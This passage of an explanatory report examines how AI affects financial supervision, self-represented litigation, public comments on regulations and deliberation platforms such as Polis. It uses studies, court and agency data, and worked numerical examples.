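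Supervisors also need better tools where there is too much data for people to read. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has a billion rows of market data a day to search for signs of abuse. Its chief executive said in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026) that it was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" to speed up this monitoring. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reports that other agencies are using AI to monitor firms' exposures and communications.

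AI tools can save regulators a great deal of time. Fernández and colleagues report that software for checking the environmental claims of green bonds cut the analysis from four hours to ten minutes at CONSOB, Italy's securities regulator. A central bank they interviewed cut its risk reviews from a week to less than a day, and its AI agent can raise issues that people checking by hand might miss. Neither example shows whether the firms then behaved better. Firms might also use AI to prepare filings that don't trigger alerts, if they can work out what the software looks for. Brazil's central bank keeps the details of its system confidential, which should make that harder.

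A regulator must also be willing to use its powers. Rathi told an event run by the technology industry's trade body that legislation would "never keep up" with AI. He said the FCA would increasingly guide firms as well as supervise them. The FCA lets firms test AI systems in its own facilities, with partners such as Nvidia, and wants to develop its approach with the industry.

Working this closely with firms gives the FCA knowledge it would struggle to get otherwise. But a regulator that learns about AI mainly from the firms it supervises may come to see the risks as they do. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. The speech isn't evidence that this has happened, and Rathi also said the FCA should expect to use its market-wide powers more often.

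### When software stands in for staff

Regulators can use AI to get more out of their staff or to manage with fewer people. The FCA's workload is about to grow because the UK government has decided to make it responsible for checking whether lawyers, accountants and company service providers guard against money laundering, a job now split among about two dozen professional bodies. This will add about 60,000 businesses to the roughly 35,500 firms the FCA already regulates, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026).

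PYMNTS expects the FCA to need software that reads filings, ranks firms by risk and directs investigators to the worst cases, because staff alone couldn't cover the increase in firms. The software would then do work the FCA might otherwise have hired people to do, rather than replace existing staff. If staff numbers stayed the same, the FCA would have about 60% fewer staff per firm. The extra work may be smaller than that suggests, because the new firms need narrower checks than a bank does. But if the software wrongly ranked a firm as low risk, fewer people would be available to notice the mistake.

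The Brazilian evidence suggests that staff cuts would also make the tools less effective. Banks responded more strongly when experienced supervisors handled the case, perhaps because those supervisors were better at interpreting and explaining concerns. If a department of 20 supervisors handles 100 alerts a month, each supervisor has five. If new software doubles the number of alerts and the government halves the department to pay for it, each remaining supervisor has 20 alerts a month and much less time to investigate each one.

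In 1983 an American regulator of savings banks moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas and lost most of its supervisors. The savings banks it oversaw then took more risks, according to a study by John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche that Degryse and colleagues cite. Modern software might have reduced the damage, but somebody would still have had to act on its warnings.

Financial authorities in developing countries broadly agree that AI should support supervisors' judgement rather than replace it, according to World Bank staff writing in the Cambridge report. A government looking for savings may disagree, especially if the tools seem to work well at first. Fernández and colleagues describe a common type of AI assistant as a "junior supervisor" that suggests questions to ask a bank and flags early signs of trouble. Human juniors learn partly by doing those tasks. An authority that stopped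 hiring them could save money for years before it ran short of the experienced supervisors whom banks take most seriously.

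## Does cheap legal help let individuals win against large organisations?

A bank supervisor can order a bank to change, but a person wronged by an organisation usually has to persuade a court or another official body to give the order, and this has often cost more than the person lost. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses to pay a customer $600, and she would have an even chance of winning if she sued, so her claim is worth $300 on average. She would drop it if a lawyer charged $800, but if an AI tool can prepare the papers for $20, it makes sense to sue. An insurer that could once safely ignore her may now face many small claims like hers.

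Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, model a customer's decision as a choice between hiring a lawyer, going to court alone and giving up. Suppose a lawyer costs $800 and would raise her chance of winning from 50% to 70%, and that preparing the case herself would take time and trouble she values at $400 without AI and $20 with it. Going alone is worthwhile if the claim exceeds the cost of preparation divided by her chance of winning, which with AI is 20 ÷ 0.5, or $40. A lawyer becomes the better choice once the extra 20 percentage points are worth more than the extra cost. With AI, that is true for claims above (800 − 20) ÷ 0.2, or $3,900.

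| Size of claim | Best choice without AI | Best choice with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Under $40 | Give up | Give up |
| $40 to $800 | Give up | Go alone |
| $800 to $2,000 | Go alone | Go alone |
| $2,000 to $3,900 | Hire a lawyer | Go alone |
| Over $3,900 | Hire a lawyer | Hire a lawyer |

The insurer loses money on claims between $40 and $800, which nobody used to bring. But it gains on claims between $2,000 and $3,900, because customers who would have hired a lawyer now use AI instead, saving the fee but winning less often. On a $3,000 claim, the customer's average gain after costs rises from $1,300 to $1,480, while the insurer's average payment falls from $2,100 to $1,500. The model holds the chances of winning fixed. However, AI might improve a customer's case, and judges might have less time for each case if many more people sue.

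### More people are suing without a lawyer

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million American federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For almost two decades, about 11% involved someone without a lawyer ("pro se"). The share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year, when there were 41,490 such cases, compared with an average of 23,210 a year from 2005 to 2022. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) puts the figure for 2026 at 29,323 by May.

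The increase in cases without lawyers came from people bringing cases rather than defending them. It was largest where the main task is to write a clear account of events, as in civil rights and consumer credit cases, and there was almost none in patent cases. The number of cases brought with lawyers stayed about the same, which suggests that most of the people who sued without one would otherwise not have sued.

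AI may not be the only cause of the rise. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* attributes it to household debt and weaker federal enforcement, since people who fall behind on debts get sued and can't afford lawyers. But debt lawsuits would mainly increase the number of self-represented defendants, and that number fell slightly. Weaker enforcement better explains part of the jump in 2025, because by October the federal consumer finance regulator had dropped or rolled back 42 actions against companies, but it doesn't explain the rise in the two years before.

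MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* quotes an expert at the National Center for State Courts who also thinks the link to AI is unproven. He points out that self-represented filings rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession. Georgetown Law puts the rise between 2008 and 2012 at 42%. But the 2025 figure was 79% above its earlier average.

Zhang and colleagues, who work for a company that tests legal AI, compared these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 court districts. Self-representation rose 6.6 percentage points more outside prison, or 5.7 after allowing for earlier trends. This supports the AI explanation, because prisoners generally have little access to chatbots. But prisoners were also less exposed to rising household debt, which could also explain some of the difference.

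The complaints themselves provide more direct evidence. Shah and Levy ran an AI detector on 1,600 of them. It flagged one of the 800 filed between 2019 and 2022, and 18% of those from early 2026. Such figures depend heavily on the detector's settings. In Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints. The Stanford researchers calibrated their method on filings with AI-invented citations, then found signs of AI in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California.

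According to EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026), self-represented proceedings in Australia's Federal Court rose similarly, from 477 to 861 in a year, though the court's figures don't link the rise to AI.

### Few win, but more of them settle

The ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* reports that people who sued without a lawyer in American federal courts lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017. AI doesn't seem to have changed the odds much. Shah and Levy found that, among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before ChatGPT and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, and clear wins stayed below 1%.

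Twice as many cases with similar odds still produce more successes. Settlements in this group rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, which is a gain for the people involved, although the data don't show how much money they received. Some companies may have settled weak cases because defending them would have cost more. *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026) reports that lawyers see invented citations and debunked arguments throughout recent suits against mortgage companies. *First Steps For Companies Facing AI-Assisted Pro Se Suits*, written by lawyers for Law360, advises companies to assess all such suits early and consistently to control costs. If that works, companies will have less reason to settle weak claims.

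AI may help people start a case more than it helps them win one. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, looked for complaints whose wording resembled AI writing, with sentences of similar length and words that chatbots overuse. These complaints had 37% more legal citations per thousand words than others filed without lawyers in the same period. Yet judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others, and they won no more often. More of them came from first-time claimants, so a few habitual litigants don't explain the pattern.

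This doesn't show that using AI harms a case. People with claims that no lawyer would take may be the most likely to rely on a chatbot, and those who edit its work carefully may have their use of AI go undetected. Many recent cases are also still open. But after filing a complaint, claimants still have to gather evidence, meet deadlines and answer the other side's arguments. Zhang and colleagues cite an October 2026 test in which the best AI model fully completed only about a quarter of the complex legal tasks.

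### Invented citations

The best-known failure is a chatbot citing a court case that doesn't exist. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves. Vaquill, a legal data company, counted 885 cases involving self-represented people and 587 involving lawyers in the United States in October.

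Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He attributes the fall largely to better AI, but some of it may be because he finds many cases late. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave his total as 712 at the end of 2025, but his current figures imply that about 940 cases date from before 2026.

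Courts have responded to fake cases in legal filings with anything from a warning to a heavy penalty. Among lawyers in the United States who had to pay, the median was $3,000, according to Vaquill. The largest sum, about $110,000, came in an Oregon case where the lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims that rested on them, which the judge called a cover-up. Someone without a lawyer may also damage her own case if the judge stops trusting the rest of her filing. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that AI can also produce arguments that hurt the person making them. These are harder to catch, since a free search can expose a fake case but not a bad strategy.

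### Appealing against a health insurer

AI tools may do more good in appeals against health insurers, where few people appeal but those who do often win. KFF, an American health policy research group, found that patients appealed fewer than 1% of the claims refused in 2023 by insurers on the federal government's marketplace. The insurers reversed their decision in 44% of those appeals. In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the public scheme for older Americans, people appealed about 12% of refused requests for advance approval and won at least partly in about 82% of those appeals.

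The benefit of AI would therefore come mainly from more people appealing. Of 1,000 refusals in Medicare Advantage, about 120 are appealed and 98 of those appeals succeed. If AI raised appeals to 400, and only 60% succeeded because the extra cases were weaker, 240 patients would win. Claimable, which drafts appeals with AI, has reported success in about 80% of its cases. That is no better than the ordinary Medicare Advantage rate, though the cases differ and a company can choose which refusals to contest.

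The law gives patients some leverage against insurers. Insurers must answer appeals, and most privately insured Americans can take a refusal on medical grounds to an independent reviewer, whose decision binds the insurer. But insurers can also automate refusals. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna had used software to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If insurers refuse many more claims, patients could win more appeals than before and still be worse off overall.

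### What experience in court is worth

Large organisations had advantages in court long before AI. The legal scholar Marc Galanter gave the standard explanation in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974). He contrasted "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, with "repeat players", who are involved in many similar cases. In a dispute over an insurance claim, the customer is a one-shotter and the insurer is a repeat player.

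Of the repeat player's advantages, AI reduces expertise the most. An insurer has specialists on call and spreads the cost of preparing its arguments over thousands of cases. The customer used to start with no expertise, but with AI she can now find out in an evening which rules apply and what evidence she needs.

AI does much less to limit the insurer's freedom to choose which cases reach a judge. Suppose a ruling on the customer's $600 claim would oblige the insurer to pay the same amount to 10,000 others, $6 million in total. If her case is strong, the insurer will offer her $5,000 to settle, and she would have good reason to accept. It can then fight a weaker case and get a ruling in its favour. Over time the law comes to suit the insurer, even if every customer with a strong case gets a good settlement. A good AI adviser might tell her to hold out for $50,000, but she would still have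 little reason to insist on a ruling that mostly helped other customers.

The insurer also writes the contract, which may send disputes to private arbitration instead of court. AI can explain that clause to the customer but can't make the insurer remove it. And an insurer can fight one small claim at a loss to discourage others, while a customer who will never sue again has no reason to build a reputation for fighting.

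Galanter thought one-shotters could gain most by forming groups that act as repeat players, such as unions and tenants' associations. A service that handled thousands of appeals could gain some of the same advantages, since it would learn which arguments work and could look for a good test case. But the customer with the best case may still prefer to settle with the insurer, and a service acting for her would have to respect that.

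### Debt collectors use the same savings

Cheaper lawsuits also help organisations that sue individuals. In the United States, companies called debt buyers purchase unpaid bills and try to collect them. Suppose a debt buyer has a 30% chance of recovering a $600 debt by suing, so a lawsuit brings in $180 on average. The debt buyer wouldn't sue if each lawsuit cost $200. If software cut the cost to $50, the debt buyer would make an average of $130 per lawsuit, or $1.3 million on 10,000 of them.

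Debt collection lawsuits are rising fast. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) reports that in four states with data, the debt buyer LVNV Funding filed nearly five times as many cases in 2025 as in 2019, and accounted for 23% of all debt cases. In Massachusetts, three debt buyers filed more than half of debt cases, according to GBH (2026). AI's role is uncertain. Stanford law professor David Freeman Engstrom told The New York Times that technology had made small debts profitable to pursue (*It's Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court*, 2026). The National Center for State Courts has suggested that filing systems using AI may be partly responsible.

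Fewer than 4% of people sued over debts have a lawyer, and many never respond. The court can then enter a default judgment, which lets the collector take money from their wages or bank accounts without proving its case at a hearing. The Journalist's Resource explains that in many states defendants have to file a formal answer by a tight deadline, sometimes paying hundreds of dollars to do so. A chatbot could draft the answer in minutes, and a debt buyer without proper records might then drop the case. But defendants still have to learn of the lawsuit, work out what it is about when they may never have heard of the company suing them, and ask for help in time.

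A court can help people who do none of this by checking the collector's paperwork itself. In 2026 Virginia and Washington passed laws requiring debt buyers to file evidence that they are suing the right person for the right amount, and requiring courts to verify it. Pew warns that courts in three states with similar rules may not check the documents thoroughly. The Los Angeles Superior Court and Stanford are developing AI to help with such checks. In early results, staff who reviewed documents with AI made 53% fewer errors and took a third less time. The court and Stanford also plan trials of AI error checks for tenants facing eviction without a lawyer, according to Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026).

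### When judges run short of time

AI lets more people bring and argue cases, but it hasn't increased the number of judges. Congress sets the number of federal judges and last increased it substantially in 1990. Shah and Levy counted the entries that courts record as a case proceeds, such as motions and orders. By mid-2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Each of these cases had 38% more entries, and cases with lawyers had 23% more.

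Federal courts have coped so far, with cases taking about as long as before. Other courts have less spare capacity. Some American state judges handle more than 100 cases in a morning, according to *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026). British employment tribunals already have the backlog of half a million claims mentioned earlier.

Suppose a judge has 2,000 hours a year for 400 cases, or five hours each. If cheap legal help raises the number of cases to 600, each gets three hours and 20 minutes. A customer with a strong claim but no lawyer could lose most from this, because she may need the judge to find the good argument in a badly organised file. Strong claims are also harder to pick out when weak ones look just as polished. Galanter noted that overloaded courts favour whoever already holds the disputed money. If a customer claims $600 from an insurer,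 the insurer keeps the money while the case waits, and the customer may accept $200 to end it.

Judges could save time by using AI themselves. More than 60% of federal judges have used it at least once, but interim guidance forbids using it to draft opinions. Shah and Levy suggest relaxing that rule or sending simple cases to a new lower court that relies mostly on AI. People could also settle disputes outside court. Law360 Canada's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports that the National Center for State Courts and the arbitration body AAA are offering courts an AI tool for this. The tool could get people an answer sooner, but a private settlement sets no precedent for other customers.

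AI in the courtroom could also restore the advantage of litigants who sue often. A debt buyer that files 10,000 lawsuits can try several versions of its paperwork and learn which one the court's software accepts, while each defendant sees only one decision. Judges could look for such tricks by rechecking a random sample of the cases the software had passed, though this would use up some of the time the software saved them.

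## What happens to public comments when they cost almost nothing to write?

When a regulator proposes a rule, it usually invites anyone to comment before it decides. Commenting is free and doesn't require a lawyer, so people whom no employer needs can use it to influence a government between elections. Officials who read comments often care about numbers, because many letters suggest that many people feel strongly. Judges, by contrast, have to decide each case on its merits, so a thousand similar lawsuits shouldn't make any one of them stronger. AI can now draft a convincing comment in seconds. This helps people who struggle with official language, but it may make comments less useful to officials.

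### Why effort makes a letter informative

Economists call an act a costly signal if it conveys information because it takes effort or money that only people who care enough, or are able enough, will spend. Suppose a town of 10,000 people proposes to close its library. Of the residents, 500 care a great deal and value being heard at 10, while the other 9,500 value it at 1. If writing a letter takes effort worth 3, only the 500 write. If 3,000 people cared that much, officials would get 3,000 letters, so officials can count letters to learn how many people care.

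Now suppose a chatbot cuts the effort of writing a letter to 0.1. All 10,000 residents write whether 500 or 3,000 of them care, so officials can't tell from the count how many do. In practice, many people wouldn't bother, but the count would then depend on who got a reminder to write.

One sponsor can also send letters in other people's names. Suppose a developer would gain 4,000 from getting the library's site. Writing 5,000 letters by hand would cost 15,000, so the developer wouldn't try it, but with AI the letters would cost 500.

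Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, made the same argument about effort in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. If AI reduces the effort to zero, he asked, "how do I know what really matters to the public anymore?"

The effort of writing a letter also kept some people who cared from commenting. If 100 of the 500 who cared worked nights or wrote poor English, a letter might have taken each of them more effort than it was worth, and the town would have received only 400 letters. With AI these 100 can write, but officials can't pick out their letters from the other 9,900.

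A letter can also contain a fact or an argument, which loses much less of its value when letters become easy to write. If one resident points out that the library is the only public building in town with a lift, officials can check whether she is right, no matter who drafted the letter or how long it took.

### What happened to job applications

The best measurements of a signal of effort losing its value come from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a short letter and a price. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024. They used an AI model to score how closely each letter addressed the job. Before ChatGPT, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher raised a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as lowering her price by about $26, when the average price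 was $149. Workers who spent longer on their letters wrote better ones and were more likely to do the job well.

In jobs posted after March 2024, the better letter was worth only about $15, so employers still gave letters some weight, but a good letter no longer predicted good work. Among letters written with the website's own AI tool, the better ones had taken less time to write. Employers also had more to read, since the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63.

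Galdin and Silbert then simulated the pre-ChatGPT market without letters. The most able fifth of workers got hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to charge more, and without letters employers had little evidence that they were worth it. The real change is probably smaller, because letters haven't become completely worthless.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used 5 million cover letters to study the launch of the same AI tool in April 2023. The correlation between how well a letter matched the job and whether the employer contacted the applicant fell by 51%, and the correlation with getting an offer fell by 79%. Weaker writers improved their letters the most. Employers relied slightly more on past reviews, which Cui and colleagues think may favour established workers over newcomers.

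Officials who stop trusting letters might similarly rely more on people they already know, such as lobbyists and large campaign groups. The comparison with employers hiring freelancers is loose, because a bad hire loses them money, while an official who misjudges public opinion may never find out.

### A vote on gas heaters in California

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted on rules to encourage people to replace gas heaters with electric ones. Manufacturers would have paid a fee on the gas furnaces and water heaters they sold. The district's staff had worked on the rules for nearly two years and estimated that they would prevent almost 2,500 early deaths. Most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments, but the board received more than 20,000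 emails opposing these rules. It rejected them by 7 votes to 5.

Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of the region's gas utility, which opposed the rules. He didn't answer questions about who paid for the campaign.

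Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the district's staff found suspicious emails. Several had come from one CiviClick address under different names, and another thanked the district's chief executive for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them said they knew nothing about the letters.

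Five replies are too few to judge 20,000 emails by, even though three of them suggested misuse. People whose names were misused may have been more likely to reply, and others may have forgotten clicking a button months earlier. The district called the result inconclusive. CiviClick's chief executive has denied using AI in this campaign, although the company sells AI tools for personalising messages. He says it contacted more than half a million people from its database, so only about 4% of them would have needed to respond.

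The headline about AI-generated comments therefore overstates the evidence. But even if all 20,000 emails were genuine, their number would be a poor measure of public opinion. One side contacted half a million people to get them, and the total depends heavily on the campaign's budget.

It is also unclear whether the emails decided the vote. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced it. Klink said the platform "made the ultimate difference", but he said so in a sponsored article. The board had other reasons to hesitate. Klink counted almost 40 local governments that opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. About 250 people joined the meeting, and many worried about the cost of new heaters. To reverse the result, the emails would have had to change two members'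 votes.

Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, describes a much smaller campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area. A software company sent the region's air regulator at least 85 letters against a rule that would phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. The regulator's staff later recommended a year's delay. The San Francisco Chronicle found that ten people named as senders said they had never written. The Bay Area Council, a business group, paid for the campaign. Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the same period, but the council wouldn't say what the money was for.

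A sponsor doesn't need to send thousands of letters if 85 can look like widespread local opposition. In March 2026, state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate the Los Angeles campaign, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026).

Campaigners for cleaner air lose in a second way, because they also depend on large numbers of supporters. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the Los Angeles rules, told Planning Magazine that every comment becomes less credible as AI comments multiply. A gas company can still send lawyers and engineers to argue its case, so a group that relies mainly on thousands of worried residents has more to lose if officials stop trusting their comments.

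### What comments changed before AI

Officials dealt with floods of comments long before chatbots. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 25 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The commission repealed the rules, and New York's attorney general later found that millions of the comments were fake, on both sides of the debate.

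A US federal agency has to consider public comments and answer the significant ones, but the law doesn't treat comments as votes. A court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored the comments. This gives a good argument some leverage, but the agency can satisfy the court by explaining why it disagrees.

Earlier research suggests that large numbers of comments achieved little on their own. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that mass campaigns have little measurable influence on final rules. It also cites a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Love's study of 854 federal rules found that even when an agency mentioned a comment by name, in about two-thirds of cases the binding text did not change.

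In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) looked more closely at what agencies change. They used AI to split EPA proposals into separate obligations, such as a pollution limit or a reporting deadline, and to find the comments that addressed each one. They then compared each proposed obligation with the final rule. Of the 36 rulemakings they chose from 2010 to 2022, 29 produced usable results, covering 12,243 proposed obligations.

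Comments addressed 684 of these obligations, or 5.6%, while the EPA revised about half of the total. Even if it had revised all 684, about nine in ten revisions would have concerned obligations that no comment had addressed. The EPA has other reasons to revise a rule, including White House review, its own reconsideration and the threat of lawsuits.

Of the obligations that at least five comments addressed, 69.0% changed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. But within any one rulemaking the difference was smaller and could have been chance, so the EPA may simply revise controversial rules more. Whether comments supported or opposed an obligation also made no clear difference.

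The study probably misses some influence, because many organisations send their comments as attached documents and Fan and Yao recovered the text of only a sample of these. Their matching could also miss a comment that led the agency to change a different part of the rule. Many of the revisions only tidied the wording.

A larger study, *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), suggests that comments have more influence. It collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 US agencies between 2016 and 2026. Where a comment could be matched to a provision that the agency later changed, the final text used the commenter's wording 11% of the time. For provisions that the agency added, it did so 26% of the time. Human reviewers confirmed 80% of the cases they checked, though similar wording doesn't prove that the comment caused the change.

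The two results are compatible because Spangher and colleagues started from comments that matched a change, while Fan and Yao started from all the obligations in a proposal, most of which nobody had commented on. A specific comment on the right clause sometimes works, but few people write one. Fan and Yao conclude that much of the inequality arises before the agency reads anything, because a proposal can contain hundreds of obligations and only some people have the time and expertise to find the ones that matter to them.

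If that is right, comments that take little effort to write do less damage to federal rulemaking than the California cases suggest, because federal agencies never gave much weight to the number of comments. They are a bigger threat to local boards, whose members may be elected and may see a full inbox as a warning from voters.

### Checking who wrote

The simplest response is to make commenters prove who they are. This stops a sponsor from using other people's names and restores some of the effort that AI removed. In the library example, suppose an identity check takes time worth 2, so that sending a letter with AI takes time and effort worth 2.1. As before, one in five of the people who care would find it very hard to write a letter unaided.

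| Cost of a letter | Letters if 500 people care | Letters if 3,000 people care |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI: 3 for most people, 12 for some | 400 | 2,400 |
| With AI: 0.1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| With AI and an identity check: 2.1 | 500 | 3,000 |

With the check, the count is more accurate than it was before AI, because the effort of commenting no longer depends on how well someone writes. It would also be unprofitable for the developer to pay for letters. Residents who barely care would want at least 1.1 each to write one, so 5,000 letters would cost 5,500, more than the site is worth to the developer.

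Real identity checks are harder for some people than for others. Some have no suitable documents, and others are afraid to give their names. A payroll clerk might not want her employer to read her comment on a rule about redundancy software. Planners interviewed by Planning Magazine worry that intrusive checks and data leaks would put people off, and one suggests asking only for a postcode. Residents could easily provide one, but so could a sponsor with a list of addresses. Another planner suggests verifying people first and then letting them comment anonymously. The Los Angeles district is considering a secure website for comments.

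California also changed its law with SB 1159, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. The law excludes AI systems from the members of the public who can comment or request records, and forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159*, 2026). People may still use AI for their own comments, provided they don't send far more than an ordinary person would.

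The ban on impersonation applies only to someone who used AI, and CiviClick says it didn't use any. The law also lets agencies use detection tools that AI companies must provide, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) describes these as tools for recognising AI-made images, audio and video. They might expose a fake speaker on a video call, but they wouldn't help with 20,000 emails. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill because they thought it would make participation harder without doing much about fraud.

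### Sorting comments by argument

Agencies can also use software to list the arguments in letters instead of counting the letters. At least seven US federal agencies already report using AI to help analyse comments. Spangher and colleagues built a research system that groups nearly identical letters and takes one from each group. An AI model then lists the claims in that letter, and other models match each claim to the provision it concerns. An official reads the argument once, even if 10,000 people send the same letter.

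The system makes a flood of letters easier to handle and less worth sending. Grouping by wording alone would miss letters that AI had rewritten in thousands of ways, but the later steps compare what the letters claim. The system still matched comments to provisions poorly at several agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration, where it had few examples to learn from.

Software that summarises comments may also lose the unusual ones. Spangher and colleagues warn that a summary could give an agency what a typical lawyer would have said, which it already knew. The summary might leave out a nurse's account of how a rule would work on a night shift, although that could be the most useful comment the agency receives.

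Sorting also discards the number of people behind each argument, which matters to anyone who thinks officials should respond to what the public wants. An agency could measure public opinion better by surveying a random sample, whose members a sponsor can't choose, or by inviting a random group of residents to deliberate. The Los Angeles board would have learned more about public opinion from a survey of 1,000 people than it did from 20,000 emails, though a survey wouldn't have shown as clearly who cared enough to act.

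### Finding the clause that matters

AI may help individuals most before they start writing. Suppose a state proposes a 200-page rule on redundancy software, and one clause gives dismissed workers 60 days to request their records. The payroll clerk would probably never read that far. An AI tool could find the clause and explain it to her, and she might know from her job that the company deletes such records after 30 days. An official could check that fact and change the deadline, even if hers were the only comment. Fan and Yao suggest that campaign groups could use tools like theirs to help people this way.

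Someone who uses AI to write a comment has to supply any facts from her own experience. Spangher and colleagues asked several AI models to comment on 558 sets of proposed rules and compared the results with what people had written. Only 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched a claim a person had made. About 60% of one model's claims were about procedure, compared with 16% of people's, and fewer than 1% drew on experience, compared with 6%. The same model opposed a proposal outright in 5% of its claims, while people did so in 30% of theirs.

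Most of the models' output also agreed least often with labour unions, and telling the models to write as a union made little difference to the arguments they used. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so current ones may do better. But even a much better model won't have information about what happens to records at the clerk's company unless she provides it.

A British service called Objector already does something similar for planning disputes. A couple in Kent designed it after spending hundreds of hours opposing a development near their home. It scans a planning application, ranks the possible grounds for objection by strength and drafts the letter. In theory, it makes a neighbour almost as well prepared as a developer's consultant. Experts told The Guardian that such tools could bring the planning system to a halt, and SB 1159 cites that warning as a reason for California's law.

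Sorting software can't remove this burden, because every valid objection needs its own answer. According to Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the EPA took three years to change a single number in its limit on fine particles in the air, and had to process 700,000 comments and publish a 200-page explanation. Caputo thinks AI could help agencies do this work, and help courts and the public check their reasoning afterwards.

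However, companies can use the same AI tools to raise hundreds of specific objections to a rule they dislike, and they gain from every year the rule is delayed. Delay would hurt a campaign group that wants a new limit on redundancy software, but it would help a group defending an existing limit, because an American agency normally has to go through the same process to repeal a rule.

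## Do deliberation platforms give citizens influence over decisions?

Officials learn little about what the public wants from twenty thousand similar emails, even if every sender is real. They might learn more from deliberation platforms, websites where people respond to one another's views on a public question while software looks for points of agreement. Governments in Taiwan, Finland, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States have used Polis, the best-known platform, according to Gelauff's *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026). The payroll clerk could take part as easily after losing her job as before.

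### How Polis finds agreement

The organiser of a Polis conversation sets a question and writes some opening statements. Participants see one short statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to statements, but they can add their own for others to vote on.

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), who include the platform's developers, explain the next steps in *Polis*. The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It leaves out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements, and fills each remaining gap with the average vote on that statement. One standard statistical method turns the table into a two-dimensional map on which people who voted alike sit close together. Another sorts the people on the map into two to five groups.

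Polis can then rank statements by how widely the groups share them. For each group it estimates the chance that a member agrees, as (1 + agreements) / (2 + votes). The extra 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody has voted, and stop one or two votes from pushing it to 0 or 1. Multiplying the groups' estimates gives the score:

score = product over all groups of (1 + agreements in the group) / (2 + votes in the group)

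Suppose 100 people discuss automation at work, and the software sorts them into a group of 90, mostly employees, and a group of 10, mostly employers. Everyone votes on two statements. The first proposes a tax on firms that replace staff with software, and 80 of the 90 and 1 of the 10 agree. Its score is 81/92 × 2/12, or about 0.15. The second proposes that firms give three months' notice before automating a job, and 55 of the 90 and 7 of the 10 agree. Its score is 56/92 × 8/12, or about 0.41. The notice period ranks well above the tax, although 62 people support it, compared with 81 for the tax.

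Small and colleagues chose this score to help protect minorities from a dominant majority. It also means that adding many supporters barely raises a proposal's score. If the larger group grew to 9,000 people who voted in the same proportions, the tax would still score about 0.15.

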